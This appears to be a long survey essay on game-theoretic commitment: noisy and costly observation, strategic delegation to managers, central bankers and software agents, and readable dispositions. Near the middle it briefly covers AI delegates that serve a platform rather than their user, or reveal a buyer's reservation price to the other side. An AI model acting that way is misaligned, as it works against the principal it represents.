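Suppose the report is right 99% of the time. In the equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens favour, the leader commits 99% of the time and holds back 1%. Over 10,000 encounters, the follower receives 198 reports that the leader held back. Of these, 99 are false, from the 9,900 times the leader committed, and 99 are true, from the 100 times it held back. A follower who reads "held back" therefore faces even odds, which make its two replies worth the same to it. It gives way in about 49% of these cases, the rate that makes the leader indifferent between committing and holding back. A follower who reads "committed" always gives way. The leader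 averages 4.78 marks, almost as much as with perfect observation. With an error rate of 10%, it would still average 4.60.

Bagwell had noticed an equilibrium of this kind in his own example. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of that example and found three when reports are 99% accurate. In one the leader never commits, in another it rarely does, and in the third it nearly always does. The third exists as long as reports are at least 75% accurate. Van Damme and Hurkens proved that such games always have an equilibrium close to the leader's preferred outcome when the noise is small. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that small noise always leaves an equilibrium close to at least one outcome of the noise-free game, except in games with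 special payoffs.

That leaves the question of which equilibrium players would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a selection theory that picks the high-commitment one. Adolph and Wolfstetter object that this theory is unusual, because it selects an equilibrium in which the players are merely indifferent over one in which each would strictly lose by deviating. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997), by Jörg Oechssler and Karl Schlag, compares several processes in which players learn, imitate or adapt. Only one of them always led to the leader's preferred outcome. The others could lead to the outcome without commitment, and in typical cases that was the only long-run result, even as the noise vanished.

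In 1999, Giovanni Maggi showed how to restore commitment without randomising. Suppose the leader has private information, for example about its costs, and a low-cost leader produces more than a high-cost one. Even if the follower knows what each type of leader would do, it does not know which type it faces. It therefore takes the report into account, which again gives the leader a reason to commit. This seems more natural than assuming that a firm deliberately randomises its output, since outsiders seldom know a firm's costs exactly.

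### Sealed envelopes in Berlin

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested these predictions with 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Each student played one of three versions of the game above, with error rates of 0, 1 and 10%. Each version had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who kept their roles for five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. The choices had neutral labels, "left" and "right". No combination of choices gave the two players equal payoffs, so they could not aim for an even split.

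In the versions with errors, each leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The experimenters wrote the wrong choice on the outside of the envelope if the leader drew chip 100 in the 1% version, or any chip from 91 to 100 in the 10% version. The follower received the sealed envelope and wrote down a reply before opening it.

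The number of leaders, out of 20, who committed in each round was:

| Round | No errors | 1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

Bagwell's prediction was most accurate at the beginning, and only when the noise was easy to notice. With a 10% error rate, most leaders held back in the first round, but the number who committed had doubled by the fifth. Huck and Müller ran another session at this error rate with 11 leaders and ten rounds. Three leaders committed in the first round, ten in the second and six in the third. Nine committed in each of the last three rounds, and the same two held back each time. One of their reasons was that committing seemed riskier, since it exposed them to the worst payoff of 1.60.

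Oddly, leaders committed less often in the last round when there were no errors than when the error rate was 1%. Huck and Müller think the simpler game bored people, who began to vary their choices for the sake of it. They are guessing from watching the participants, though most of the leaders who did not commit had not had a bad experience with committing. Some may instead have wanted to share the gains more fairly.

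Followers mostly believed the report in the envelope. In the noisy versions, fewer than 8% of those who read "committed" stood firm, compared with about 10% of those who saw a commitment in the error-free version. Leaders learned to take advantage of this. If followers always believe the report, a leader facing a 10% error rate expects 4.48 marks from committing and 3.52 from holding back.

The experiment is clear evidence against the loss of commitment, but weaker evidence for van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium. The leaders' final choices fit it well, since 19 out of 20 is close to the predicted 99% and 9 out of 11 is close to the predicted 90%. The followers' choices fit less well. Over all the noisy rounds, those who read "held back" gave way about one time in seven, while the equilibrium prediction is 49% at the lower error rate and 37.5% at the higher one. Huck and Müller had too few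 such cases in the final rounds to reject the equilibrium statistically. A simpler explanation is that followers trusted a report that was usually right.

That trust was also profitable. With these payoffs, a follower should act on a report with a 10% error rate as long as it thinks the chance of commitment is between 10% and 90%. In the last round of the five-round session, 14 of 20 leaders (70%) committed. At that rate, a report of "held back" was true about four times in five. Bagwell's follower ignores the report because every leader makes the same choice, but the choices of the leaders in Berlin varied.

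In a follow-up experiment reported in *The quality of the signal matters*, Müller tested whether the followers had given way simply because they knew that the other player had moved first, and concluded that the quality of the report explained the result instead. Huck and Müller also caution that a game with more than two possible outputs might settle between the two predictions.

### Followers who must pay to look

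A follower may have to pay to learn exactly what the leader did. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies this in contests, where rivals spend effort or money to win a prize. For example, two pressure groups might lobby over the same bill, and the group that moves second can pay to find out how much the other has spent.

The second group never pays the fee in equilibrium, however small it is, because it can already work out what the first group will spend and would learn nothing by looking. The first group realises that nobody will check, so it spends what it would have spent if both had moved at the same time. In *The Fragility of Commitment* (2013), Morgan and Várdy extended the result to standard models of competition in output and in price. In the two-firm example, a tiny fee for looking raises the follower's earnings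 from 900 to 1,600 and cuts the leader's from 1,800 to 1,600.

The leader would like to give the follower a reason to look again by being unpredictable, but in these games it cannot do so credibly. If it were indifferent between making 40 and making 60, it would earn more by making 50, because of the way its profit varies with output. It would therefore choose a single output instead of mixing. The Berlin leaders had no option in between, so mixing can work in their game. Várdy found in 2004 that when players have a short list of possible actions, some mixed equilibrium preserves the leader's advantage if the cost of looking is low enough.

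Commitment also survives if the follower pays to see a result that depends partly on luck. Morgan and Várdy compare this to a long-jump competition. The second jumper may know how hard the first one tries, but not how far the jump went. Learning the distance is worth a small fee, so the second jumper looks, and the first jumper's effort can influence what the second one does. In lobbying, by contrast, the money spent may be easy to discover while its effect stays hidden until the vote, so the follower can buy only information it could have worked out for itself.

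Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* reaches a result more favourable to the leader by letting the follower buy a report of any precision short of perfect. If the leader is the favourite to win, there is an equilibrium in which it randomises and keeps its whole advantage. But Pelosse's leader can delegate the random choice to a trusted party, which seems to remove the temptation that defeats the leader in Morgan and Várdy's model.

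Morgan and Várdy also tested costly observation in the laboratory. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that the leader's advantage survived when the fee for observing was low and disappeared when it was high. This fits Várdy's theory for games with few actions better than the claim that any fee destroys that advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* suggests a reason, since commitment regains its value in models where players make occasional mistakes, which give the follower a reason to observe the leader's move.

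### An inspector who is nearly sure

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that the results against commitment are themselves fragile because they require a follower who has no doubt about the leader. Real followers have some doubt about a leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, so they gain something from observing the leader's move, and commitment can then benefit the leader. The argument is convincing up to a point, but a follower with only slight doubt gains little from looking.

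In the two-firm example, looking at the leader's move is worth little to a follower who is already nearly sure of it. Suppose the follower thinks the leader has made either 60 or 40, and can pay to find out which. At even odds, it should pay up to 25. If it is 90% sure that the leader has made 60, looking is worth 9. If it is 99% sure, looking is worth about 1, compared with expected earnings of just over 900. A fee of 5 would therefore deter the follower who is 99% sure, but a follower at even odds would still gain by paying it.

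The same reasoning applies to somebody who inspects an AI agent before dealing with it. Suppose a developer has announced that the agent will never go back on a quoted price, and a trading partner is 99% sure that the agent has this rule. The partner can test the agent's code for the rule, and the test is right 95% of the time. If the test indicates that the rule is missing, the partner should still be about 84% sure that it is there. A partner who would deal with the agent at anything better than even odds will do so whatever the result, and so has no reason to run the test. The developer could then remove the rule without losing this partner's business, and the partner's confidence would no longer be justified.

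A commitment that others can inspect is therefore least secure when everybody already takes it for granted. If agents of the same kind sometimes break their rules, inspection stays worthwhile, and an agent that keeps its rule gains from passing. Making inspection free or compulsory solves only part of the problem, because a partner can still dismiss a doubtful result as an error. A test that is sometimes inconclusive but otherwise never wrong would be more useful here than one that always gives an answer and is wrong 5% of the time. Even a partner who was 99% sure that the agent had the rule would have to believe a result showing that it didn't.

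## A manager with a published pay contract

In the two-firm market, the leader has to keep its output at 60 even though it would earn more by cutting to 45 once the follower has settled on 30. An owner can solve this problem by hiring a manager whose pay makes 60 the manager's preferred output. Economists call this strategic delegation. A principal gives a delegate an objective different from its own, so that rivals respond to the delegate. John Vickers published a model of it in 1985. Two more models followed in 1987, in Sklivas's *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* and Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*.

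### A bonus for every unit sold

As before, production costs nothing and the price is 120 minus total output. The owner of the first firm publishes a contract that bases its manager's pay on profit plus 30 for each unit sold, so the manager acts as if each unit cost 30 less to make than it does. The second firm's manager maximises profit. The managers know each other's contracts and choose their outputs at the same time.

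The bonus makes each unit worth 30 more than its price to the first manager, who therefore makes 60 units when the rival makes 30. The second manager's best reply to 60 is still 30, so neither wants to change. The first owner earns 1,800, the same profit as a leader, without producing anything early. The bonus need not raise the manager's total pay, because the owner can lower the fixed salary to offset it.

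If the two bonuses are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the first manager makes (120 + 2*s*₁ − *s*₂)/3 units, and the second makes (120 + 2*s*₂ − *s*₁)/3. Raising one firm's bonus by 3 therefore adds two units to its own output and cuts its rival's by one.

Fershtman and Judd use a slightly different contract, which rewards a weighted average of profit and sales revenue. This contract would have no effect here, because profit equals revenue when production is free. But suppose each unit cost 40 and the price were 160 minus total output. A contract that put 25% of the weight on profit and 75% on revenue would make the manager count only 10 of the 40 as a cost, which has the same effect as the bonus of 30.

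The second owner can publish a bonus too. An owner's best bonus is a quarter of what remains after subtracting the rival's bonus from 120, which is 30 against a rival with no bonus and 24 against a rival that pays 24. In equilibrium both pay 24. The owners' profits are as follows, with the first owner's listed first:

| | Second owner pays no bonus | Second owner pays 24 |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner pays no bonus** | 1,600, 1,600 | 1,024, 1,792 |
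| **First owner pays 24** | 1,792, 1,024 | 1,152, 1,152 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the owners. Each firm makes 48 units instead of 40 and earns 1,152 instead of 1,600. Buyers gain, because the price falls from 40 to 24. Fershtman and Judd also show that the firm with lower costs makes a larger share of total output than it would without such contracts. The bonuses shrink as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason to offer one.

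The owners could avoid the dilemma by ordering their managers to make exactly 40 units, whatever the rival did. A bonus raises an owner's profit only if it makes the rival's manager cut back, and a manager with a fixed order will not cut back. Fershtman and Judd acknowledge that this is also an equilibrium, and a better one for the owners. They think it is unrealistic because owners write contracts before they know demand, and want a manager who can adjust to it. That manager can also adjust to a rival's contract, so a bonus can be worthwhile again.

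### When firms compete on price

The bonus works because a rival that expects more output from the first firm produces less itself. If firms set prices instead, a rival that expects the first firm to charge more tends to raise its own price, so an owner gains by making its manager less aggressive.

Suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, and production again costs nothing. Each firm sells 84 units, minus 3 for every dollar of its own price and plus 2 for every dollar of its rival's price. An owner can discourage price-cutting by docking the manager's pay for each unit sold.

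| Deduction per unit | First firm's price | Second firm's price | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $21 | $21 | $1,323 | $1,323 |
| $5.33, first firm only | $24 | $22 | $1,344 | $1,452 |
| $5.60, both firms | $25.20 | $25.20 | $1,482 | $1,482 |

If the rival kept its price at $21, charging $24 would reduce the first firm's earnings to $1,296. The contract increases the first firm's earnings only because the rival's manager knows about it and raises the rival's price to $22. The rival gains even more than the first firm because it still charges less. When both owners use such contracts, both firms earn more than they did at the start because their customers pay higher prices.

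Sklivas also found that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and more collusive when they choose prices. An owner who does not know whether firms compete on quantity or price could therefore publish the wrong objective.

### Contracts that rivals cannot see or trust

The first owner would not offer the bonus if the contract were secret. Suppose the rival expects the usual 40 units and makes 40 itself. A hidden bonus of 30 would lead the first manager to make 55, the price would fall to 25, and the firm would earn 1,375 instead of 1,600. If the rival instead believed in a bonus of 30 and made 30 units, the owner could earn more by secretly paying no bonus, so the rival would not keep believing in one.

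Katz (1991) showed in *Game-Playing Agents* that hidden contracts cannot serve as commitments if everyone knows both that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz thought these conditions would typically fail. When they do, terms that the principal chose for other reasons may also commit the agent. For example, a firm might pay its sales staff a commission because it cannot watch them work. Rivals who know that commissions are normal in the trade can then expect aggressive selling without reading the contracts.

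A published contract commits the owner only if the owner can't amend it in secret. Once the rival has settled on 30 units, cancelling the bonus earns the first firm an extra 225, which can leave both owner and manager better off. A rival who foresees this will treat the published contract as if it were hidden. Fershtman and Judd assume that firms seldom change managers' contracts, and that rivals would learn the true incentives through repeated dealings.

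Open renegotiation, by contrast, can preserve the contracts' strategic value. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* studies two firms whose owners can revise their contracts before the final versions become common knowledge. The owners can use the outcome without renegotiation as a threat while they agree on something better. In the two-firm example, they could earn anything from 1,152 to 1,800 each. They would earn 1,800 by making 30 units apiece and sharing the monopoly profit.

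Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) proved a stronger result in *Observable Contracts*. When delegates know each other's contracts, any Pareto-optimal outcome, meaning one where no player can do better without another doing worse, can become the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

A cap on pay shows roughly how contracts can support cooperation. Suppose each manager's pay rises with profit until the firm earns 1,800, and then stops rising. If both managers make 30 units, each firm earns exactly 1,800 and neither manager has a reason to make more. If one owner removes the cap, the other firm's manager sees this, no longer expects the rival to stop at 30, and makes at least 40 units. The owner who removed the cap then earns 1,600 or less. This contract also permits less cooperative equilibria, so it does not achieve the full result.

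A contract could also refer to the rival's contract, for example by setting a bonus of 24 only if the rival pays one. Against that contract, an owner who offered a bonus would earn at most 1,152, so both would do better to offer none. Contracts that refer to each other can become circular. Peters and Szentes, in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, avoid this by writing contracts in a formal language and giving each text a code number, which other contracts can use as an input. Competitors who used such contracts might face legal trouble, since Fershtman and Judd suspected that even paying a manager to raise a rival's profits could count as a device for collusion.

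### Managers who fight back

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets* (2004), Huck, Müller and Normann tested the two-firm game at half scale, which halves the outputs and divides the profits by four. They recruited 72 students at Humboldt University in Berlin, half as owners and half as managers. In each of 15 "years", owners chose between a contract based on profit alone and one with a sales bonus. Everyone in the market saw the contracts, and the managers then each chose an output of 16, 20, 24 or 28.

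Each of the three versions had 24 students. In the first, the same two firms competed throughout, and managers chose an output four times a year. In the second, firms met a new rival each year, but managers still chose four times a year. In the third, firms also met a new rival each year, but managers chose only once a year.

In theory, every owner should have offered the bonus. Owners did so in only 18%, 16% and 27% of cases in the three versions. In the second version, none of the 12 owners offered it in the last five years. The managers' behaviour explains why. When the contracts differed, average outputs were:

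| | Prediction | Same rival | New rival, four choices a year | New rival, one choice a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager with a bonus** | 28 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 26.3 |
| **Manager without a bonus** | 16 | 23.0 | 21.5 | 20.6 |

Managers without a bonus refused to give way, even though this reduced their own pay. In the version with fixed rivals, when only one owner offered the bonus, that owner averaged 293 points, well below the predicted 450 or so. When neither owner offered it, each earned about 420. In all three versions, an owner did better without the bonus, whatever the other owner chose.

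Huck and colleagues think the managers disliked earning less than their rivals. If so, the public contracts did not fully describe the managers' objectives, and an owner who relied on the contracts alone would have misjudged how the other side would respond.

The theory's prediction for price competition also failed in the laboratory. Potters and Yang (2019), in *Delegation with complements and substitutes*, studied games in which a player's best reply to more cooperation is to cooperate more too. Principals did not give their agents the cooperative incentives that the theory predicted. The agents were already more cooperative than in equilibrium, so such incentives may have seemed unnecessary.

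Evidence from real firms is mixed. Bloomfield found signs that firms adjust their production when rivals disclose that they pay executives partly for revenue, but found no similar evidence for undisclosed contracts. This fits the theory well, since only a visible contract should change a rival's behavior. But when Chopin estimated how pay varied with profits and sales in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, the results did not confirm the model.

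### Delegates in an ultimatum game

Delegation can also change how people feel about an offer. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the responder either accepts or rejects the offer, leaving both with nothing if they reject it. In theory, a responder could gain by visibly hiring a delegate who gets paid only for accepting generous offers. A proposer doesn't need a commitment device, because a responder who cares only about money should accept almost any offer.

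Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, found that proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. Responders may have been less inclined to punish a greedy offer from a third party, especially as rejecting it could also hurt the delegate. When proposers could not observe a responder's delegation, the responder's share fell, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. Hiding a delegate's terms can therefore be worse than having no delegate.

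If delegation brings an advantage, people also have a reason to lie about it. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) describes an ultimatum game in which the responder could not verify whether a third party had really made the offer. A significant number of proposers chose the offer themselves but claimed to have delegated the choice. Even when the delegate is real, instructions may not be enough to control what they do. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* found that intermediaries treated a proposer's limits much like a non-binding suggestion, after allowing for the offers that the limits ruled out.

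### A central banker who dislikes inflation

A government that promises low inflation has the same problem as the leader who would rather cut back. Once firms and workers have agreed on wages based on the promise, the government can raise output for a while by allowing more inflation than they expected. Firms and workers foresee this and agree on higher wages, so the country gets more inflation without the extra output. In 1985, the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed that the government delegate monetary policy to an independent central banker known to dislike inflation more than the public does.

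The disadvantage is that such a banker does less to protect output from unexpected shocks. Suppose the government wants no inflation and output 2% above normal, and cares equally about missing either target, with large misses counting disproportionately. If one point of surprise inflation adds one point to output, inflation averages 2% when the government sets policy. A banker who gives inflation four times as much weight reduces the average to 0.5%. But if a shock would cut output by 5%, the government would allow enough inflation to limit the loss to 2.5%, while the banker would accept a loss of 4%. In this example, appointing the banker benefits the public as long as the standard deviation of the shocks is below about 4.6 points. Rogoff concluded that the banker should care more about inflation than the public does, but not exclusively.

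### Delegating to software

An owner who uses software to set output or bid in auctions also has to give it an objective. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) asked whether users should give such software truthful information. In their model, each user enters a few figures, such as production costs, and the agents then play the same game many times. The agents minimise regret, meaning that in the long run each does about as well as it could have done with any single fixed action.

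In one example, the price is 1 minus total output and each firm has a unit cost of 1/2. If both users enter the true cost, each firm earns 1/36. If one user enters 3/8 instead, its agent produces more, the other agent learns to produce less, and the first firm's profit rises to 1/32. In equilibrium, both users enter 2/5 and each firm earns only 1/50. These profits are in the same proportions as 1,600, 1,800 and 1,152 because understating costs to one's own agent has the same effect as the manager's bonus.

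The other agent adapts only to the output it observes and never reads the false figure, so an objective can influence a rival without being public if play lasts long enough. However, the user must leave the figure unchanged, and a slow-learning rival would give the user time to change it. Unlike the managers in Berlin, these agents also never try to punish one another, so a user who makes their agent more aggressive can expect the other agent to give way.

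A false report is not always possible or profitable. Users in this model cannot report a negative cost, so firms with no production costs could not copy the bonus contract. In a companion study of auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users prefer to tell their agents the truth when the winner pays its own bid. Users gain by lying when the winner pays the second-highest bid, although a person bidding directly under that second rule has no reason to lie.

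Commitment can also hurt customers when software sets prices. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes 2025 work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, who treat the choice of a pricing algorithm as the leader's move. If the leader uses a regret-minimising algorithm and the follower responds nearly optimally, prices rise above the competitive level.

Delegating to a program can also commit the person who delegates, even if nobody else reads the program. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which people behaved more fairly in bargaining games when they acted through a programmed agent. In another game, groups that had to reach a shared target or risk a loss succeeded more often when their members chose or programmed agents to play for them. This is probably because people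 could not abandon their plan mid-game out of anger or disappointment.

In the group game, however, individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves. Other studies in the review found that delegation made dishonest behaviour more likely. People may also refuse a delegate that would benefit them. In the negotiations studied in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 44% of participants preferred an AI adviser and only 19% preferred an AI delegate, although the delegate produced the largest gains.

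A rival who knows which AI model a delegate runs on may still not know how it will bargain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which delegated bargaining results still varied substantially from one principal to another. An AI delegate may also weaken its principal's position by giving the other side an honest and useful answer, as *Loyal Agents* (2026) points out. For example, a buyer's agent might truthfully reveal the buyer's reservation price.

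The owner in the two-firm game chooses the manager's contract, but a user whose agent comes from the platform that runs the market may not have that control. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (2026) notes that such an agent may answer to the platform, and that certifying its loyalty to the user remains an open problem. If the user published their instructions to the agent, a trading partner who read them correctly could still mispredict what the agent would do.

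## People whose dispositions others can read

An owner who wants an aggressive manager can write a contract that rewards aggression. A person's temper or conscience can also work as a commitment, without a contract, if other people know about it. Economists and philosophers have asked when such a trait benefits the person who has it, and whether it could become common without anyone choosing it.

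### A responder who refuses low offers

In an ultimatum game over 10 coins, suppose the proposer must offer at least 1. A responder who cares only about coins will accept 1, so a proposer who knows this offers 1 and keeps 9. Another responder resents unequal offers so strongly that they would refuse anything below 4, even though they would lose the coins they refused. A proposer who knows this offers 4, and the responder accepts. Because of their resentment, this responder gets three more coins than the first, without having to refuse anything.

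Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari built a theory on reasoning of this kind in 1992. In their method, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, people play according to their preferences, and the preferences that bring higher material payoffs, such as coins or offspring, spread. In their example, players knew each other's preferences, and a taste for reciprocity was evolutionarily stable, which means that a few newcomers with different preferences could not displace it. Güth (1995), in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives*, applied the approach to people who retaliate even though the damage is already done. Such people can be more successful than those who don't retaliate.

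The advantage disappears if nobody can see the trait. A proposer who can't tell responders apart gets 6 by offering everybody 4. Offering 1 yields 9, but only from responders who accept it, so it is the better choice when fewer than a third of responders are resentful. The resentful ones then reject the offer and get nothing, while the others get 1. If more than a third are resentful, proposers offer everybody 4, and resentful people earn no more than the rest.

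Suppose the proposer recognises a resentful responder with probability *v* and otherwise treats them as ordinary. While resentful responders are rare, they average 4*v* coins each and an ordinary responder gets 1. The trait therefore spreads if proposers recognise it more than a quarter of the time.

To help its holder, a disposition that others can read must also influence what they do. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, note that selfish maximisation of money explains behaviour well in many experimental markets, and they ask which environments favour reciprocators instead. In a market with many buyers and sellers, one person's readiness to refuse a bad price hardly affects the prices others offer.

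### Anger, guilt and blushing

The economist Robert Frank argued that emotions make people carry out threats and promises that they would otherwise drop. In one of Frank's examples, a thief considers stealing a $200 briefcase. Pressing charges would cost the owner $300 in lost earnings, so a thief who expects a calculating victim has little to fear. An owner known to lose their temper over theft is a worse target, because they would go to court anyway.

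Guilt can support a promise in the same way. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If guilt would subtract more than 1 from someone's payoff for betraying a cooperator, that person prefers to cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate. Like the house buyer's bet, the guilt penalizes one of the person's own options, but it involves no third party whom the other side could pay to cancel it.

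Other people still have to know that the guilt is there. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that being known to blush is a great advantage in situations that require trust, even though a blush may embarrass someone by revealing a lie. Frank developed the argument in a 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*. Anyone can claim to be honest, so the claim proves little. Blushing, tone of voice and the movements of certain facial muscles are harder to control, so they give better evidence of what a person feels.

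### When a cooperative disposition pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier asked whether a self-interested person could have reason to become someone who keeps agreements even when cheating would benefit them more. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action that benefits them most at the time. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people they believe are also constrained maximisers and defects against everyone else.

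Gauthier considered people "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public before acting.

There are four possible results for a person in such a meeting, as *Morals by Convention*, a thesis on Gauthier's theory, explains. They can exploit the other person, cooperate with them, fail to cooperate, or be the one exploited. Gauthier's illustration gives these results payoffs of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. The argument then needs three quantities:

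- *r* is the share of the population who are constrained maximisers.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser fails to recognise a straightforward maximiser, who does recognise them and exploits them.

Everybody starts from the 1/3 that they would get without cooperation. A constrained maximiser gains 1/3 in each successful meeting with another, and loses 1/3 each time a straightforward maximiser exploits them. A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 from each person they exploit. Their average payoffs are therefore:

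Constrained: 1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3

Straightforward: 1/3 + 2*rq*/3

The first is larger when

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/*r*

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than straightforward ones only when the chance of mutual recognition (*p*) is more than three times the chance of being exploited (*q*). With *p* at 0.6 and *q* at 0.15, constrained maximisers get an average payoff of 0.41 and straightforward ones 0.38. If *q* rises to 0.25, the averages are 0.39 for constrained maximisers and 0.42 for straightforward ones.

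| Share who are constrained | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 75% | 2.33 |
| 90% | 2.11 |

The first few cooperators in a population of cheats need to be very good at recognising one another, because they seldom meet. Even when nearly everybody is a cooperator, two cooperators who meet must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as a cooperator who meets a cheat is to be exploited, because exploiting a cooperator adds twice as much to a person's payoff as cooperating with one.

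This model leaves out the possibility that one constrained maximiser may fail to recognise another and defect while the other cooperates. Franssen's *Constrained maximization reconsidered* amends the argument to include this case. With Gauthier's payoffs, and if each person judges the other independently, the condition keeps the same form. A constrained maximiser's chance of recognising another must then exceed their chance of trusting a cheat by the multiple in the table.

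Franssen's more serious objection is that the calculation shows only what one person should choose on entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If both parties are rational and choose their dispositions with each other in mind, both will choose constraint only under narrow conditions.

Another problem is that a constrained maximiser who has found a willing partner would then gain by cheating, as *Morals by Convention* points out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise raises the question of why anyone should expect people to carry out a visible intention if they would benefit from ignoring it. Gauthier answered that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The objection is convincing if a disposition is just a plan, because people can change their plans. It is weaker against Frank's account, because people cannot simply decide to stop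 feeling guilty. Gauthier's argument therefore seems to need something like Frank's psychology.

### Which preferences survive

Gauthier's model has only two dispositions, but Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, let people have any preferences over the outcomes of a game. Random pairs from a population play the game, each person acts on their own preferences, and the material payoffs determine whose preferences spread. Roughly, an outcome is stable if no small group of newcomers with other preferences could enter and do better than the people already there. Which outcomes can be stable depends on what people can see of each other's preferences.

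**If preferences are fully visible, a stable outcome must be efficient.** An outcome is efficient if no other way of playing, adopted by everybody, would give a higher average material payoff. Suppose everybody defects in the prisoner's dilemma above and gets 1. Newcomers arrive who defect against the original population but cooperate with each other, which they can do only because they can tell whom they are facing. They get 1 from the original population, as everybody does, and 2 from one another, so they spread.

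**If preferences are invisible, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with material payoffs.** Others can't recognise newcomers with different preferences and treat them differently, so a preference helps its owner only through the actions it leads them to take. If the population's behaviour is not an equilibrium, some other action would give a higher payoff against it, and newcomers who prefer that action will spread. Every strict equilibrium, in which each player would do worse with any other action, is stable. This includes mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

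For outcomes without randomisation, the efficiency result still holds when preferences are almost always visible, and the equilibrium result still holds when they are almost never visible. However, an inefficient strict equilibrium that is stable when preferences are never visible may stop being stable if they are visible even very rarely.

Suppose each player independently recognises the other's preferences with probability *v*, and newcomers cooperate only when they recognise another newcomer. If two newcomers both cooperate, they get 2 each. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3, which is still more in total than the 1 each they would get if both defected. Newcomers therefore average 1 + *v* against each other and 1 against everybody else. Even if *v* is 1%, they do slightly better than the original population.

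This does not work in every game. In a stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if both hunt stag and 3 each if both hunt hare, while anyone who hunts stag alone gets 0. Newcomers who hunt stag only when they recognise each other would often end up hunting stag alone. In a population of hare hunters, they do better than the hare hunters only if *v* is above three-quarters.

The efficiency result also depends on a wide enough range of preferences. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007) examines particular traits, including overconfidence, and offers a method that also covers imperfectly observed preferences. Suppose people in the two-firm market differed only in how much they enjoyed selling, and everybody could see this. The trait would have the same effect as the manager's sales bonus, so evolution would favour an enjoyment worth 24 per unit, and each firm would earn 1,152. Reaching the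 efficient 1,800 would require people who limit their output with their own kind and retaliate against anybody else.

### Mimics and the cost of checking

Newcomers who recognise each other by a sign are vulnerable to anyone who can copy it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mimic who shows the sign and then defects gets 3 from each cooperator it fools, and the cooperator gets 0. If copying were easy, mimics would multiply until the sign no longer predicted cooperation. Frank's argument therefore requires signals that are hard, but not necessarily impossible, to fake.

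Frank's account of scrutiny explains why honest people and mimics may coexist. In an example from his 1988 book, two cooperators get 4 each and two defectors get 2 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. A cooperator who gives up 1 to examine possible partners carefully can be sure of finding another cooperator, and so nets 3. A cooperator who accepts a partner at random gets, on average, 4 times the share of cooperators in the population.

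If fewer than 75% of people are cooperators, cooperators do better by looking. Defectors can then deal only with each other, so they get 2 and become rarer. Above 75%, cooperators stop looking and defectors exploit them. Frank concludes that the population should settle at 75% cooperators. If looking reduced a cooperator's payoff by 0.4 instead of 1, the share would be 90%, but some defectors would remain as long as looking reduced the payoff at all.

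The cooperators pay for all of this checking. When defectors are rare, each cooperator would rather not pay the fee, but defectors stay rare because cooperators check.

Dekel and colleagues take the degree of visibility as given, which leaves open whether evolution would produce it. Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin addressed this in 2019 with a model in which the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Greater sophistication directly reduces people's fitness, but in some encounters it lets them mislead less sophisticated people about their preferences. Heller and Mohlin found that, essentially, only efficient outcomes can be stable. Under further assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from cheating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. Efficient outcomes can therefore be stable even when some people can hide their preferences, as long as the ability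 to deceive reduces fitness enough.

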